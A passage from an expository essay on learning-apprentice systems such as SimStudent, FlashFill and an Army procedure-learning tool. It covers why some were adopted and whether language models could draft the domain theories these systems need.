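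Some units used the result much more than others. One gave the team a standing ovation, while another that was about to leave the country had little interest in new tools. The procedure for creating storyboards spread by word of mouth, because one soldier could use it without affecting anyone else and its storyboards looked like the ones people already made. A more powerful procedure for managing reports of significant events was much less popular. It was probably too specific to the unit that had helped design it, and it worked only if everyone involved switched at once.

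Units could get an improvement within days or weeks, compared with 18 months for a normal software release. Some units later proposed new procedures themselves, including one that tracked equipment automatically instead of in a table that soldiers edited by hand.

Myers and colleagues, who built the tool, claim wide adoption but give no count of regular users or of the procedures they ran. The Army used it in real operations, which is more than LEAP or ODYSSEUS achieved. But much as before, a specialist worked between the expert and the program. This specialist could now demonstrate a procedure instead of programming it, and typically wasn't a professional software engineer. The team was preparing an editor that would let users see and change what the system had learned, and warnings about loops that would run an unusually large number of times. It expected these safeguards to let it open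 the learning tool to everyone.

### Teaching a tutor by solving problems

School exercises suit a learning apprentice well, because a teacher can demonstrate each step and a few known operations can explain most steps. SimStudent, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began developing in the mid-2000s, learns rules for tutoring software this way. The teacher solves a problem in the tutor's interface, and SimStudent searches for a combination of operations that would produce each entry. It can then try further problems and ask the teacher whether its steps are right.

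In a made-up exercise, a teacher adds 2/5 and 2/5 and enters 4 as the new numerator. A program that knows addition and multiplication can explain the 4 as either 2 + 2 or 2 × 2, and this example doesn't show which is right. If the program tries 1/5 + 3/5 next, it may multiply the numerators and enter 3. When the teacher rejects that answer, the program rules out multiplication. She doesn't have to explain anything, and checking the answer takes her a moment.

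The theory takes little work to build here because arithmetic operations are easy to program and useful in many exercises. The program also has to learn when to apply a step. In this exercise, adding the numerators is correct only because the denominators are equal, and two examples with equal denominators would not show that they need to be. A teacher can reveal that the program hasn't learned this condition by setting 1/2 + 1/3. She can recognize a wrong answer even if she has never seen the program's rules, whereas a soldier may not know what a wrong procedure has changed.

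### What the exceptions have in common

FlashFill and the Army's tool worked with a small set of actions inside software that people already used. Their designers could describe text operations or changes to a display without describing the user's profession. CAP filled in only four values for each meeting. Users of all three could judge a result by looking at a column of names, a storyboard or a suggested room, without following a proof.

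These features help, but they don't guarantee success. LEAP also had a narrow field, and a designer could inspect its circuits. But its host program was too slow for larger circuits, and LEAP would have needed a much larger theory to be useful to professionals. DISCIPLE reached the War College even though its ontology was laborious to build, but DARPA sponsored the work, and the college had a problem to analyse and officers who could spend hours teaching the program.

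The consequences of a mistake also seem to matter. A user can easily undo a wrong surname or change a suggested meeting room. The Army restricted who could teach its tool partly because a faulty procedure could do damage. There are only a few cases, and most of the evidence comes from the systems' own developers, so it can suggest what made deployment easier but can't show which feature was decisive.

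### Could a language model supply the theory?

Some of the old work now looks much easier to automate. The Army's team had to write software that translated basic changes on the screen into actions a person would recognize. In UI-Mate, the 2026 system for teaching computer agents, a language model describes each action from pictures of the screen before and after it. Language models also have many of the concepts that engineers once had to add by hand, such as surnames or, for the loudspeaker factory, the idea that glue can soften in heat.

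A theory that supports proofs has to be correct as well as broad. Suppose a model drafts the 65 beliefs behind the Dipmeter Advisor's rule, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 65 are right is 0.99⁶⁵, or about 52 per cent, so an expert would still have to check them. DISCIPLE's approach tolerates more errors, because the program only needs plausible facts to offer the expert. A model could probably suggest better ones than DISCIPLE-OPS did, though the expert might agree more readily with a well-written reason that wasn't her own.

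The recent systems still leave much of this checking to people, such as UI-Mate's users and the teachers who work with ValiAssist. Neither study measured whether correcting a model's theory takes less work than writing one by hand. To test this directly, researchers could have a model draft a theory of loudspeaker assembly, then compare the time engineers take to correct it with the time they need to write one from scratch. Both theories would then have to explain the same new cases. The correction time would have to include the search for facts the model had left out. As LEAP's missing capacitance showed, omissions are harder to find than false statements because the draft contains nothing to correct.
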